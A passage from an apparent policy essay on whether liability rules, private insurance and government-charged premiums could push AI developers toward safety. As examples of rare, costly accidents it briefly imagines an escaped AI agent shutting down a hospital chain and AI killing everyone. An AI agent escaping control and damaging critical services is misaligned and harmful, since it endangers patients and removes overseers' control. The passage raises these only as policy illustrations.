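American politicians have shown more interest in liability itself. In September senators discussed a "duty of care" that would make developers prove they were taking reasonable precautions, but Reuters (2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*) couldn't establish what would count as reasonable. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, though Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability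 Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) expects conflict over who pays.

David Sacks, now on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the White House Accord. If a company's internal team reported a safety problem, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover its executives' personal liability. The risk of losing coverage would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage anyone from reporting it in writing.

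### Which harms a premium can reach

Liability and insurance work best when losses are frequent, easy to measure and small enough to pay for. When self-driving cars crash, for example, the victims know who hit them, and after a few thousand claims an insurer can tell which company's cars are safer. For such losses, though, liability and reputation may already provide most of the incentive to be careful. Trout cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large spills made them safer.

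Insurance could therefore improve AI safety most by covering accidents that are too rare for a company to learn from but small enough for an insurer to pay for, such as an escaped agent shutting down a hospital chain and causing $2 billion of damage. The developer's logs would help show whose agent was responsible. A specialist insurer could require developers to contain every test properly, but no developer has to buy such a policy today.

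Liability fails when victims can't identify who harmed them. Someone who loses his savings to a criminal using a freely downloaded model may never learn which model it was, and its developer may no longer exist. Courts also can't easily deal with harm that has many causes, such as the closure of local newspapers. If AI killed everyone, no plaintiff, court or insurer would be left to hold the developer liable.

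A charge that a company pays in advance avoids this last problem, because it discourages risk without anyone having to collect a claim. Trout has suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums for disasters that no private insurer could cover. For an extinction risk, the premium would really be a tax, which the government could spend on safety research. But the government would need a reasonable estimate of the odds. If it charged for $500 billion of harm and put the chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, the precaution would reduce the premium by only $0.25 billion, and the company would still not buy the precaution.
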